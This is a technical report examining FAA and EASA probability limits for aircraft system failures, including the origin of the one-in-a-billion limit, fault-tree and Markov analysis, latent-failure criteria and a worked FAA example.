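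The older method comes from an advisory committee that sent its proposals to the FAA in August 2002, with a letter reproduced in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis Harmonization and Technology Update*. According to MathPages, European regulators adopted the method. The FAA's *Draft AC 25.1309-1B* (2022) gives one formula for the third step, the average of the probabilities on N flights. In the published circular, the FAA keeps that average only for an element that someone checks before each flight. For an element whose state is unknown at the start of the flight, the FAA takes the probability that the element has failed by the end of the flight and divides it by N.

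MathPages correctly objects that the new formula does not specify which flight to use, and the choice matters. For the backup in the earlier example, the probability of having failed is 5 × 10⁻⁵ after the first flight and about 10⁻² after the 200th. Dividing by 200 gives 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ for the first flight and 5 × 10⁻⁵ for the 200th.

However, the formula makes sense if the flight is the last one before the check. A part can fail only once between checks, so its probabilities of failing on the first flight, the second and so on add up to the probability that it has failed by the end of the last flight. Dividing by N gives the average probability that the failure begins on a given flight. The FAA's equation supports this reading because it starts from such a sum over N flights. So does the FAA's basic definition, which counts how many times a failure condition occurs.

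MathPages suggests that the FAA probably intended something like this, and describes it as a mistake. In the draft, the probability for each flight includes the chance that the element failed before takeoff. The older formula therefore averages the probability that the failure is present, whenever it began.

The two readings agree for any failure condition that the crew would notice at once, including the example of the active part and its backup. They can differ greatly if the whole failure condition is hidden. Suppose a cargo fire-suppression system fails silently at 10⁻⁵ per hour, mechanics check it every 1,000 hours, and the average flight lasts five hours. The failure begins about 10⁻⁵ times per flight hour, which just meets the limit for a major failure condition. But the system is out of action on about 1 flight in 200, and dividing that by five hours gives 10⁻³ per flight hour, a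 hundred times the limit. The system would pass on this second reading only if its failure rate multiplied by the exposure time were below 10⁻⁴, as in MathPages' *The Arsenal Companion*. With the same check interval, it could fail no more than about once in ten million hours.

MathPages argues convincingly that the time a fleet spends flying with a hidden failure matters more than how often the failure begins. In one of its examples, a hidden failure that leaves an airplane one step from catastrophe occurs seven times in the life of a fleet. The fleet makes 70 flights in that state if each occurrence lasts ten flights, and 70,000 if each lasts 10,000. The failure rate is the same in both cases, but the danger is a thousand times greater in the second.

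The older formula also has a weakness. The fire-suppression system is out of action about 0.5% of the time on both two-hour and ten-hour flights, but dividing by flight length gives 2.5 × 10⁻³ per flight hour for the shorter flights and 5 × 10⁻⁴ for the longer ones. Because a fire could start at any moment, the 0.5% is easier to interpret than either hourly figure.

A further objection, also correct, is that the FAA confuses elements with failure conditions. The two new cases depend on whether "the element" has been checked, but the result is supposed to apply to a whole failure condition, which often combines a part that is checked before each flight with one that isn't. The example of the active part and its backup fits neither case.

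MathPages goes too far in concluding that manufacturers cannot use the published appendix to show compliance at all. The FAA kept the general instruction to calculate the probability of the failure condition for each flight, add up the results and divide by the number of flights. That instruction alone gives the 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ in the earlier example. The FAA added the instruction to divide by one hour in the published version, but MathPages attributes it to the 2022 draft. In that draft, the FAA only told manufacturers to evaluate such failure conditions per flight.

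The defect therefore mainly affects failure conditions that are hidden as a whole, many of them classed as major. A manufacturer with such a failure condition would be wise to agree with the FAA beforehand on which quantity to calculate. It could also propose the older formula, since the circular is not binding. The industry's own guidance, ARP4761, may not resolve which quantity to use. According to MathPages, an example of hidden failures in ARP4761 also calculates how often the failure condition begins, and its result is the same whether or not anyone checks for the condition before each flight.

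## Where the limits come from and what the acceptable region means

Whatever method a manufacturer uses to calculate an average probability, it compares the result with a limit. The best-known limit, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for a catastrophic failure condition, goes back to British work on Concorde in the 1960s.

Until the early 1960s, certification rules mostly told designers what to build. Vincent (2021), in *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments*, quotes an early code that required guards on chain sprockets. Rules like this suited systems that worked separately. The automatic landing systems of the early 1960s had so many connections and dependencies that their safety was no longer obvious. Authorities began to specify a level of safety instead, and left designers to show that their systems met it.

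### The argument for one in a billion

In its 2024 circular, the FAA recounts how the British Civil Aviation Authority arrived at the figure. The argument has four steps:

1. Severe accidents happen about once per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour.
2. About 10% of them result from hazards in the design of the airplane's systems, which gives 10⁻⁷.
3. In a new design, all catastrophic failure conditions together should therefore have a probability of no more than 10⁻⁷ per hour.
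4. An airplane has no more than 100 such failure conditions, and each receives an equal share.

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

The Concorde standard stopped at the third step. It had a figure for the total but none for an individual catastrophic failure condition, because designers were supposed to prevent any single failure, however unlikely, from causing such a condition. While certifying Concorde, the British authority found that analysing every hazard to check the total was laborious and somewhat impractical. It added the fourth step when it extended the scheme to its general airworthiness requirements. The FAA adopted the British scheme in 1982, and the values have not changed since.

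EASA is more open about the fourth step in *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, part of the European rules and guidance for large airplanes, where it says the figure of about one hundred was "assumed, arbitrarily." Nobody can tell whether an airplane meets the 10⁻⁷ target without analysing all its systems together, so the assumed count was used to set a limit that engineers can check for one failure condition at a time.

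### How well the premises hold

Vincent starts from a different accident rate, roughly four per million hours from all causes in the 1970s. Ten per cent of that is 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, so the 10⁻⁷ target is a fourfold improvement, whereas in the British version it only keeps accidents caused by systems at their past rate. The two starting figures may count different things, since EASA's covers "serious" accidents from operational and airframe-related causes. If the authorities had started from four per million and asked for no improvement, the limit would have been 4 × 10⁻⁹.

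Flying has also become safer. The recent average quoted by the JATR chair, one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights, is a little under 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour if the average flight lasts two hours. A target of 10⁻⁷ for systems alone would therefore allow them to cause about half as many fatal crashes as all causes do now. Repeating the British calculation with the recent rate gives a limit of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, five times stricter than the present one. The FAA defends the old values by arguing that systems in service have remained acceptably safe. That record is good evidence for the whole method, including backups and engineering judgement, but weak evidence that 10⁻⁹ is the right number within it.

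The 10% share was a rough estimate, and any such share depends on how investigators assign causes. The two 737 MAX crashes, for example, involved a faulty sensor, a design error and the crews' responses, so they could count as systems accidents or as something else. The share also fits poorly with how engineers now use the limit. It presumably included accidents caused by system design errors, but the FAA intends its figures mainly for random hardware failures. Hardware failures alone can therefore use up the whole allowance and leave nothing for design errors.

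The count of 100 is the weakest premise. The FAA notes that later generations of airplanes have more safety-critical functions, but it gives no count for today's airplanes. If an airliner had 300 catastrophic failure conditions, each at its limit, their combined rate would be 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, three times the target.

The true total is probably lower than such a sum, because many failure conditions should be well below their limits. If the 300 averaged a tenth of the limit, they would add up to only 3 × 10⁻⁸. Simple addition also counts some crashes twice, for example when one electrical failure produces two catastrophic failure conditions at once.

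On the other hand, the catastrophic class may now include more failure conditions than it did. In *AMJ25.1309*, an earlier European guidance text, the 100 assumed failure conditions were those that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. The FAA now also includes any that would kill two or more people, including people on the ground beside the airplane, even if the airplane could still land.

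The count also depends on the level of detail. Vincent says only a few conditions at the level of the whole aircraft, such as an unrecoverable loss of control, can lead to catastrophe. Engineers who list failure conditions system by system will find many more.

Small changes to all three figures change the limit a lot. Suppose the accident rate was between one and four per million hours, the systems' share was between 5% and 20%, and the count was between 50 and 500. The limit could then be anywhere from 10⁻¹⁰ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The argument therefore supports a very small limit, but not specifically one in a billion.

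### The region and its edge

The FAA presents the limits as a chart, with severity increasing from left to right and probability increasing upwards. A line runs from the upper left to the lower right, and failure conditions below it are in the acceptable region.

Each probability word covers a range on this chart. "Remote," for example, runs from about 10⁻⁵ down to about 10⁻⁷. A major failure condition rarer than 10⁻⁷ still complies, because the lower end of the range is not a requirement. However, each failure condition has to meet its own limit, so a manufacturer cannot use one that is a thousand times rarer than required to offset another that is slightly too frequent.

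The FAA allows calculated results to exceed the limits because the data are imprecise, which is also why it wrote "on the order of." A result may be up to twice the limit for a major failure condition and up to three times the limit for a hazardous or catastrophic one. For very small probabilities, the FAA may accept a larger factor case by case.

A catastrophic failure condition calculated at 3 × 10⁻⁹ may therefore pass. If all 100 assumed failure conditions used this tolerance, their total would be 3 × 10⁻⁷. The tolerance is easy to defend if engineers have already chosen pessimistic failure rates, because the true probability is likely to be below the calculated one. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Safety Assessment of Systems and Equipment in Small Aircraft* (2021) allows a result slightly above the limit only if the analysis is conservative and the authority agrees. The FAA also asks manufacturers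 to treat uncertainty conservatively, but it does not make the factors of two and three conditional on this. If engineers apply the tolerance to best estimates, they get a looser limit.

### How much worse each class is supposed to be

One way to justify a sloping line is to allow each class the same expected harm, which is the harm from one event multiplied by its maximum allowed rate. Because the limit falls a hundredfold with each step up in severity, the harm per event would have to rise a hundredfold. If a minor event counts as 1, a major event would count as 100, a hazardous event as 10,000 and a catastrophic event as 1,000,000.

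The class definitions only partly fit these weights. The hazardous class can include one death, and every event with two or more deaths is catastrophic. The table gives the expected deaths from a single failure condition exactly at its limit.

| Failure condition | Deaths per event | Limit per flight hour | Expected deaths per billion flight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 1 | 10⁻⁷ | 100 |
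| Catastrophic | 2 | 10⁻⁹ | 2 |
| Catastrophic | 100 | 10⁻⁹ | 100 |
| Catastrophic | 300 | 10⁻⁹ | 300 |

The limit is consistent with equal harm across the severity classes for a crash that kills 100 people. It is 50 times stricter than equal harm would require for an accident that kills two, and three times too loose for the loss of an airliner with 300 people on board. Equal harm would also require a similar number of failure conditions in each class, but the regulators assumed a number only for the catastrophic class.

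EASA asks only for a "logical and acceptable inverse relationship" between probability and severity, and neither regulator claims that expected harm is equal across the classes. The hundredfold steps are best understood as a convenient scale that keeps the worst outcomes far rarer than the others.

### What the limits add up to over a fleet

Even a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour, which seems negligible for one airplane, can matter over the total hours flown by a successful type. In 100 million flight hours, a failure condition at the catastrophic limit is expected to occur 10⁸ × 10⁻⁹, or 0.1, times, so the chance that it occurs at least once is 1 − exp(−0.1), about 10%. The last column of the table assumes 100 catastrophic failure conditions, each at this limit.

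| Fleet flight hours | Expected events from one failure condition | Chance of at least one | Expected events from 100 failure conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.01 | 1% | 1 |
| 100 million | 0.1 | 10% | 10 |
| 1 billion | 1 | 63% | 100 |

In the middle row, the expected number of catastrophes is ten, and the chance of having none is about 1 in 22,000, even though each individual failure condition will probably never happen.

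Fleets of this size exist. According to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), an airliner type might make between 100 million and a billion flights during its life, and the Airbus A320 series had already made more than 62 million. At two hours per flight, 62 million flights take 124 million hours. A billion flights take two billion hours, in which a single failure condition at the limit would be expected to happen twice.

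For the largest fleets, then, the numerical limit is less strict than the term "extremely improbable," which means that nobody expects a single occurrence during the life of the aircraft type. To keep the chance of any occurrence in a billion flight hours near 10%, a manufacturer would need a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. The FAA partly addresses this difference by telling manufacturers not to apply the figures without the qualitative guidance.

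The FAA also states that the values "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations." Although the British authority derived them from an accident rate, adding up the limits does not predict how many airplanes will crash. The real number is lower than the sum to the extent that failure conditions are well below their limits, as many should be, and that some conditions engineers class as catastrophic will not kill anyone when they happen. Design errors, maintenance mistakes and wrong assumptions about pilots increase the real number, but the calculation does not include them.

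The disclaimer is therefore accurate, but it leaves the FAA without a stated target for all system failures together. Such a target would be easier to check against experience than the individual limits. If systems caused catastrophes at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, a fleet would have about ten in 100 million hours, which is enough to notice. A single failure condition at 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻¹⁰ per hour would most likely not have happened at all by then. Vincent argues for a permanent process that uses operational data to test the assumptions in safety assessments, and says that no systematic process of this kind exists.

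### Splitting one failure condition into ten

Because each failure condition has its own limit, whether a design passes can depend on how engineers divide up the list. Suppose the loss of all attitude displays has a calculated probability of 8 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. This exceeds the limit, even with a tolerance of three. If the team replaces this condition with ten narrower ones, each with a probability of 8 × 10⁻¹⁰, all ten pass, although the airplane is the same and its pilots will lose their displays just as often.

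The FAA has no rule aimed at this problem, but several of its instructions make splitting harder. Airplane-level failure conditions do not depend on how designers implement a function, and the calculation for each condition must include every combination of failures and events that contributes to it. A team cannot list "displays lost through a power failure" and "displays lost through overheating" as two catastrophic failure conditions with separate limits, because both have the same effect.

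The one-hour rule for failure conditions that arise only in certain phases of flight makes it harder to meet the limit by splitting a condition by phase. On a ten-hour flight, the displays in this example have an 8 × 10⁻⁸ chance of failing. If the team divides the flight into ten equal phases, each has a probability of 8 × 10⁻⁹ per flight. Dividing by one hour gives 8 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, so all ten exceed the limit. The rule gives less protection on short flights. On a two-hour flight, splitting into ten phases gives 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each, which could pass as "on the order of" the limit.

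In the final assessment of the whole airplane, engineers look for failures that are worse in combination, but they do not have to add up the probabilities of all catastrophic failure conditions and compare the total with 10⁻⁷.

Splitting a failure condition is legitimate when the parts have different effects. A blank display and a misleading one affect the pilots differently, for example, so they belong on separate lines. The authority has to judge whether each distinction reflects a real difference in effect, and the FAA asks for early coordination on the hazard assessment, when that judgement is easiest to change. A limit on the total probability across failure conditions would be a stronger safeguard. Computers can easily do the addition that seemed impractical in the 1960s, but failure conditions accepted on engineering judgement alone have no number to add.

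Splitting is one example of a wider weakness in risk matrices, which are charts that sort risks into bands by severity and probability. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that these charts can give very different risks the same rating and can rate the smaller of two risks as worse.

The aircraft limits can produce such a reversal. A hazardous failure condition that kills one person and has a probability of 9 × 10⁻⁸ per hour meets its limit, with 90 expected deaths per billion flight hours. A catastrophic condition that kills two people and has a probability of 8 × 10⁻⁹ per hour exceeds its limit, even though it leads to only 16 expected deaths over the same number of hours. The rule requires the manufacturer to fix the catastrophic condition, although working on the hazardous one might save more lives.

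Ratings and numerical targets can also disagree. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) describes an event with a medium risk rating before safety measures and a low one after them. Either rating could plausibly meet the same numerical target, such as a maximum of one sideways runway excursion per million taxi operations. The airliner scheme is less exposed to this problem than many matrices because its bands have numerical boundaries. It also serves mainly to accept or reject a design, so reversals matter less than they would if authorities used it to rank risks or divide up a safety budget.

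### Limits for other aircraft

The FAA used the same argument for small airplanes and reached a limit a thousand times looser. According to the FAA's *AC 23.1309-1E* (2011), single-engine airplanes under 6,000 pounds (about 2,700 kg) had about one fatal accident per 10,000 flight hours in restricted visibility. About 10% of accidents came from failures in the airplane's systems, and past service suggested about ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions per airplane:

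10⁻⁴ × 0.1 ÷ 10 = 10⁻⁶

The FAA set stricter limits for larger and more complex small airplanes, which have lower fatal accident rates.

| Aircraft | Minor | Major | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class I: typically one piston engine, up to 6,000 lb | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Class II: typically a turbine or several engines, up to 6,000 lb | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Class III: typically over 6,000 lb | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ |
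| Class IV: typically commuter airplanes | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Airliners | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁹ |

For Class I airplanes, the maximum failure rate falls tenfold with each step up in severity, so one catastrophic event counts as much as ten hazardous ones, compared with a hundred on the airliner scale. Because these airplanes have only a few seats, the tenfold step comes closer than the hundredfold one to keeping expected deaths equal across severity classes.

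The smaller number of people on board does not explain the whole difference. If every failure condition were at its limit, each person's risk would be 10⁻⁵ per hour in a Class I airplane with ten such conditions and 10⁻⁷ per hour in an airliner with a hundred. The individual risk is therefore a hundred times higher in the small airplane, regardless of how many people are on board.

That factor of 100 comes from the accident records, so the aircraft with the worst history get the loosest limit. The FAA says the criteria also reflect service experience and the reliability of the whole airplane, and that stall speed, handling and pilot workload affect how well pilots cope with failures. Cost is another reason for the looser limit, because if a strict one made modern displays too expensive, owners would keep their old instruments and flying could become more dangerous. The FAA reports that potentially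 catastrophic failures in small airplanes have mostly involved the primary flight instruments in cloud or poor visibility.

The FAA recognizes that a small airplane with high performance, many complex systems and considerably more than ten catastrophic failure conditions may need a lower limit than its class would suggest. The airliner limit stays at 10⁻⁹ whether an airplane has 50 such conditions or 500.

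ASTM uses the same four sets of limits but assigns them by passenger seating and engine type. Seating alone would have held some of the smallest airplanes to a stricter standard than before, so ASTM added engine type as a stand-in for low-speed performance, complexity, pilot workload and available power. As a result, replacing a small airplane's single piston engine with a turbine makes its limit for catastrophic failures ten times stricter, even though the FAA describes turbines as more reliable and simpler to operate. The FAA's circular, however, allows a simple turbine airplane with a stall speed under 61 knots to count as Class I if it otherwise resembles a traditional piston airplane.

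ASTM's engine categories do not cover electric vertical takeoff and landing (eVTOL) aircraft, which companies are developing as air taxis. Vincent reports that EASA planned to apply the airliner limit of 10⁻⁹ to those that carry passengers over congested areas, with 10⁻³ for minor failures. An air taxi could therefore face a limit a thousand times stricter than a piston airplane with the same number of seats. EASA probably chose the airliner limit because people who buy a ticket, and people who live under the route, expect the safety of an airliner and have little control over the risk. It cannot have derived the figure from eVTOL accident records, because these aircraft had barely entered service.

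*Advances in UAV Avionics Systems Architecture, Classification and Integration* (2025), a research review, not a regulation, gives drones the same four limits as airliners. It describes a catastrophic failure as one that prevents continued safe flight or landing and is expected to kill several people. In an airliner, these two effects nearly always occur together. A drone has nobody on board, so a crash kills people only if it hits them or another aircraft. If one in a thousand crashes over farmland were deadly, a drone that crashed once per million flight hours there would cause a fatal accident only once per billion hours. Over a crowded stadium, almost every crash of the same drone might be fatal.

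## Dividing a limit among components

A limit such as 10⁻⁹ per flight hour applies to a whole failure condition, but different companies build the displays, sensors and power supplies whose failures could cause it. Each company needs a requirement for its own product, so engineers divide the limit among the parts early in the design. Once they have failure rates for the actual parts, they combine these rates and compare the result with the limit.

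### From the failure condition down to the parts

Engineers use fault trees for both jobs. Below each event in the tree is a gate, which shows how the events underneath combine to cause it. Under an OR gate, any one of the lower events is enough, so engineers add the probabilities. Under an AND gate, all the lower events have to happen, so engineers multiply the probabilities, provided the events are independent. (Adding slightly overstates the result, because it counts flights with two of the events twice, but the error is negligible when the probabilities are small.)

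For example, an airplane that makes one-hour flights might have an objective of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for the loss of all attitude displays. The screens could fail, lose power or lose attitude data. An OR gate joins these three branches, so their shares must add up to no more than 10⁻⁹. The team might allow 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the screens and 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ each for power and data.

Each branch then needs an AND gate, because no single failure may cause a catastrophe. In the power branch, the main supply to the primary displays has to fail while the standby display's battery is dead. If the main supply fails no more than once in a million hours, the battery may be dead on up to 3 flights in 10,000:

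10⁻⁶ × (3 × 10⁻⁴) = 3 × 10⁻¹⁰

A battery that fails undetected once in a million hours meets that figure if mechanics check it every 300 hours. Suppliers now have two failure rates to meet and airlines have a maintenance interval to follow, which together keep the branch within its share of the limit.

Other splits would give the same product. For example, the main supply could fail ten times as often if mechanics checked the battery every 30 hours. Engineers start from the failure rates that suppliers can probably achieve, and they revise the shares when one part turns out worse than expected and another fails less often than its share allows.

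### Minimal cut sets

Working through the tree gate by gate gives the wrong answer if the same part appears in two branches. Suppose the primary displays and the standby each fail at 10⁻⁵ per hour, and both depend on one power supply that fails at 10⁻⁶ per hour. Each side of the AND gate then has a 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ probability of failure on a one-hour flight. Multiplying the two gives 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰, well within the limit. But a power supply failure alone blanks every display, so the true probability is just over 10⁻⁶, more than 8,000 times higher.

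Engineers avoid this mistake by reducing the tree to its minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events sufficient to cause the failure condition. Let P mean that the primary displays fail, B that the standby fails and S that the supply fails. The pilots lose all attitude displays if (P or S) and (B or S) happen. Multiplying out the brackets gives four combinations: P with B, P with S, S with B, and S with itself, which is just S. S is sufficient alone, so the larger combinations that include it are not minimal. The minimal cut sets are S alone and P with B.

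A cut set with only one member is a single failure that causes the failure condition, so engineers can spot a forbidden design from the list before they estimate any failure rates. Once they have the rates, they multiply the probabilities within each cut set and add the results.

### From the parts back up

The rates for the finished design come from the failure modes and effects analysis. A part usually has several failure modes that belong in different fault trees. For example, a display unit might fail at 10⁻⁵ per hour, with 80% of failures blanking the screen, 15% producing obviously wrong output and 5% showing a believable but wrong attitude. The tree for lost displays would use 8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and the tree for misleading displays 5 × 10⁻⁷.

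Such percentages can be hard to defend. The FAA accepts that it is impractical to examine every part inside a modern unit built from microcircuits, so engineers often analyse the unit by function, asking what happens if an output is missing or wrong. To make up for the lost detail, they can assume that every failure of the unit causes the failure condition under study. In this example they would enter the full 10⁻⁵ in the tree for misleading displays, which is twenty times too high if the 5% is right.

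Working upwards from parts can also miss unusual failures, because engineers typically list only the dominant failure modes. The FAA gives the example of an intermittent short circuit in the path of a monitored signal, which could prevent the monitor from detecting a fault. Engineers are more likely to find this failure if they start from the failure condition and ask what could defeat the monitor, so it helps to work in both directions. In either direction, they assign no rate to software errors and leave them out of the calculation.

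### The FAA's worked example

Appendix D of the FAA's 2024 circular contains an example fault tree for a catastrophic failure condition with seven minimal cut sets. The probability of an active failure is its rate multiplied by the example's average flight time of 2.5 hours. For a latent failure, the rate is multiplied by an exposure time, which ranges from 10 to 1,000 hours.

| Cut set | Failures | Calculation | Probability per flight |
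|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A001, L001 | (10⁻⁷ × 2.5) × (4 × 10⁻⁶ × 1,000) | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 2 | A002, L003 | (2 × 10⁻⁵ × 2.5) × (10⁻⁶ × 10) | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 3 | A004, L003 | (10⁻⁵ × 2.5) × (10⁻⁶ × 10) | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 4 | A004, L005 | (10⁻⁵ × 2.5) × (10⁻⁶ × 10) | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 5 | A002, A005 | (2 × 10⁻⁵ × 2.5) × (10⁻⁶ × 2.5) | 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 6 | A003, L004 | (6.5 × 10⁻⁷ × 2.5) × (10⁻⁷ × 10) | 1.6 × 10⁻¹² |
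| 7 | A002, L001, L002 | (2 × 10⁻⁵ × 2.5) × (4 × 10⁻⁶ × 1,000) × (5 × 10⁻⁶ × 100) | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Total | | | 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ |

The circular gives L003 in cut set 2 and L005 in cut set 4 a failure rate of 10⁶ per hour, but the exponent is missing a minus sign. This report uses the correct rate, 10⁻⁶ per hour, which the probabilities beside the two entries confirm.

Dividing the total by the length of the flight gives the average probability per flight hour:

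(2.2 × 10⁻⁹) ÷ 2.5 ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹⁰

The design therefore barely meets the catastrophic limit of 10⁻⁹. Using each latent failure's average probability, instead of its probability at the end of the exposure time, would give about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Cut set 1 accounts for 45% of the total, so it is the obvious place to start improving the design. The number of failures in a cut set is a poor guide to its importance. Cut set 7 needs three failures, one more than cut set 6, but is about 60 times more likely because its latent failures can stay hidden for much longer.

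### Why the design still fails

Although the total is within its limit, the FAA marks three of the seven cut sets as non-compliant. They break the separate limits on latent failures, which apply when two failures together can cause a catastrophe and one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight.

Cut set 1 breaks the 1/1000 criterion because the probability of L001 alone reaches 4/1000 by the end of its 1,000-hour exposure time. Checking for L001 every 250 hours would reduce that probability to the limit.

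Cut sets 2 and 3 break the residual-risk criterion, under which a catastrophe must still be "remote," or on the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, after a latent failure has happened. Once L003 has failed, a failure of either A002 or A004 would cause the catastrophe. Their rates add up to 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which exceeds the limit even with the factor of two that the FAA allows.

The FAA reaches the same conclusion but uses the wrong numbers. It adds the probabilities per flight, 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, and labels them as per flight hour, which overstates the residual risk by a factor of 2.5. The error matters more for cut set 2, which the FAA also finds unacceptable by itself. The correct rate for A002 is 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, exactly at the edge of the tolerance, so cut set 2 could arguably pass if A004 did not share its latent failure.

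The two problems need different remedies. Checking for L003 every 5 hours instead of every 10 would halve its probability but leave the residual risk unchanged, because the criterion assumes that L003 has already failed. To reduce that risk, the manufacturer would have to make A002 and A004 rarer or add another layer of protection so that two failures were no longer enough. It could instead detect L003 within a single flight, so that the criterion no longer applied.

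An average failure rate can hide both kinds of danger. Suppose a latent failure has a probability of one in a million, and the active failure that completes the catastrophe occurs once in a thousand hours. The product is 10⁻⁹ per hour, but people on an airplane with the latent failure face a risk a million times the catastrophic limit. A latent failure with a probability of 1/10 and an active failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour give the same product, but a tenth of all flights would take off one failure away from a catastrophe. The residual-risk criterion rules out the first design, and the 1/1000 criterion rules out the second.

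A design that meets both criteria must still meet the overall limit. A latent failure with a probability of 1/1000 combined with an active failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour gives 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the limit. The FAA points out that if the latent failure's probability is 1/1000, the active failure rate must be no higher than 10⁻⁶ per hour. If the active failure rate is 10⁻⁵ per hour, the latent failure's probability must be no higher than 1/10,000.

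Neither criterion applies to cut set 7, because it requires three failures. In 2022 the FAA had proposed applying the 1/1000 limit to any latent failure that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic failure condition, unless the manufacturer showed that this was impractical. Garmin, which makes avionics, objected that the limit would apply no matter how many other failures also had to occur. The FAA agreed and moved the broader limit into its guidance, as one acceptable way to show that a latent failure stays hidden for as short a time as possible.

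Manufacturers still have a general duty under the rule to eliminate such latent failures as far as practical and otherwise minimise the time they stay hidden, unless the system would meet its limits even with the latent failure present. The FAA prefers automatic monitoring that alerts the crew. Where that is impractical, it prefers frequent checks, such as a self-test at power-up, to scheduled maintenance at long intervals.

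### The ban on single catastrophic failures

Designers must assume that any single element can fail on any flight, "regardless of its probability," as the FAA puts it. If a part's failure would destroy the airplane, the manufacturer therefore cannot justify the part by calculating that it fails only once in a trillion hours. The rule is sensible because nobody could observe enough parts for long enough to confirm such a rate. If the design instead relies on two independent parts that each fail once in 100,000 hours, engineers can at least check both rates against experience.

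The exceptions are narrow. Engineers may disregard a failure if any knowledgeable and experienced person would conclude that it would not occur, but the FAA does not let them use probabilities to make that argument. Section 25.1309(b) also does not cover some dangers that fall under other rules, such as engine rotor parts that break through the engine casing. The FAA removed jammed flight controls from that paragraph as well, because manufacturers cannot practically calculate probabilities for them.

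The 2024 amendment gave calculation a larger role in the rules for thrust reversers, which redirect an engine's thrust forwards to slow the airplane after landing. Manufacturers previously had to show that pilots could still control the airplane if a reverser deployed in flight. They may now show instead that an unwanted deployment meets the requirements of section 25.1309(b) for a catastrophic failure condition. The FAA had already accepted this approach as equally safe for many designs.

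One commenter, Air Tech Consulting, opposed the change and cited three in-flight deployments within a year. The FAA replied that none was a real deployment. Each involved either a false warning or a failed primary lock. When the primary lock failed, the reverser door moved slightly until the secondary lock caught it, so the AND gate worked as intended.

In June 2023, after the comment period had closed, a reverser deployed in flight on a FedEx MD-11. The MD-11's reversers had not been certified under the reliability approach, but Boeing had relied on a safety assessment for the parts of the flight envelope where it had not shown that the airplane stayed controllable. The event shows that a reverser can deploy in flight, but it is weak evidence about such assessments because the FAA does not say where in the envelope it happened.

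### When a fault tree is not enough

A fault tree shows which failures must combine, but it handles changes over time poorly. If the order of failures matters, or if repairs depend on which parts have failed together, engineers can use a Markov model instead. This is a set of states, such as "both parts working" or "one failed," with a rate for each move between states. The FAA recommends these models where fault trees are hard to use, but warns that they often become more complex when a system has many states.

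MathPages' *Failure Rates and Normalized Probabilities* describes a case in which two parts can each fail unnoticed for the life of the airplane, but a periodic test reveals when both have failed. Suppose each part fails at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the airplane flies for 60,000 hours, and the test takes place every 1,000 hours.

An engineer using a fault tree would have to choose an exposure time. With 60,000 hours, the probability that both parts have failed by the end of the airplane's life is about 1 in 300. With 1,000 hours, it is 1 in a million. Neither is right, because the test limits how long both parts can be out of action together but never detects a part that has failed alone. A Markov model that tracks all three states gives about 1 in 9,000 just before the last test.

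Markov models can also include monitors that miss some failures. Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions*, modelled a search drone that is either working normally, damaged but under control, or crashing. They assumed that its flight computer fails at 10⁻⁴ per hour. If a separate monitor detects the failure, it limits the drone's speed and sends it home. If the monitor misses the failure, the drone crashes. With C as the share of failures that the monitor catches, and 10⁻⁸ per hour for dangerous faults in the monitor itself, the crash rate is about:

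10⁻⁴ × (1 − C) + 10⁻⁸

The monitor must catch more than 99.91% of the computer's failures for the two together to stay below their limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour. The required share rises to 99.991% if the computer fails ten times as often and drops to 91% if it fails one-hundredth as often. These percentages are requirements for a design that nobody has yet built or tested, so they don't show that a monitor can achieve them.

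The formula leaves out the possibility of a second failure during the return. Giacomossi and colleagues put the probability of one at no more than 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ for a ten-minute return and incorrectly describe this as below the limit for a hazardous failure condition. The omission is harmless because the second failure matters only after the first. Multiplying the second failure's probability by the first failure's rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour gives at most 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, a small part of the allowance.

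### How much depends on independence

All these calculations multiply probabilities at the AND gates, which is correct only if the failures are independent. Even a slight dependence between failures can change the result enormously.

If two identical channels each fail at 10⁻⁵ per hour and their failures are independent, the probability of losing both on a one-hour flight is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰. If 1% of each channel's failures instead come from a cause that also disables the other channel, these shared failures occur at 0.01 × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, which makes losing both channels a thousand times more likely. The table shows the effect of other shares. The 1% is an illustration, since the circular gives no figure for how many failures are shared.

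| Share of a channel's failures that disable every channel | Probability of losing both of two channels | Probability of losing all of three channels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 0.01% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.1% | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ |
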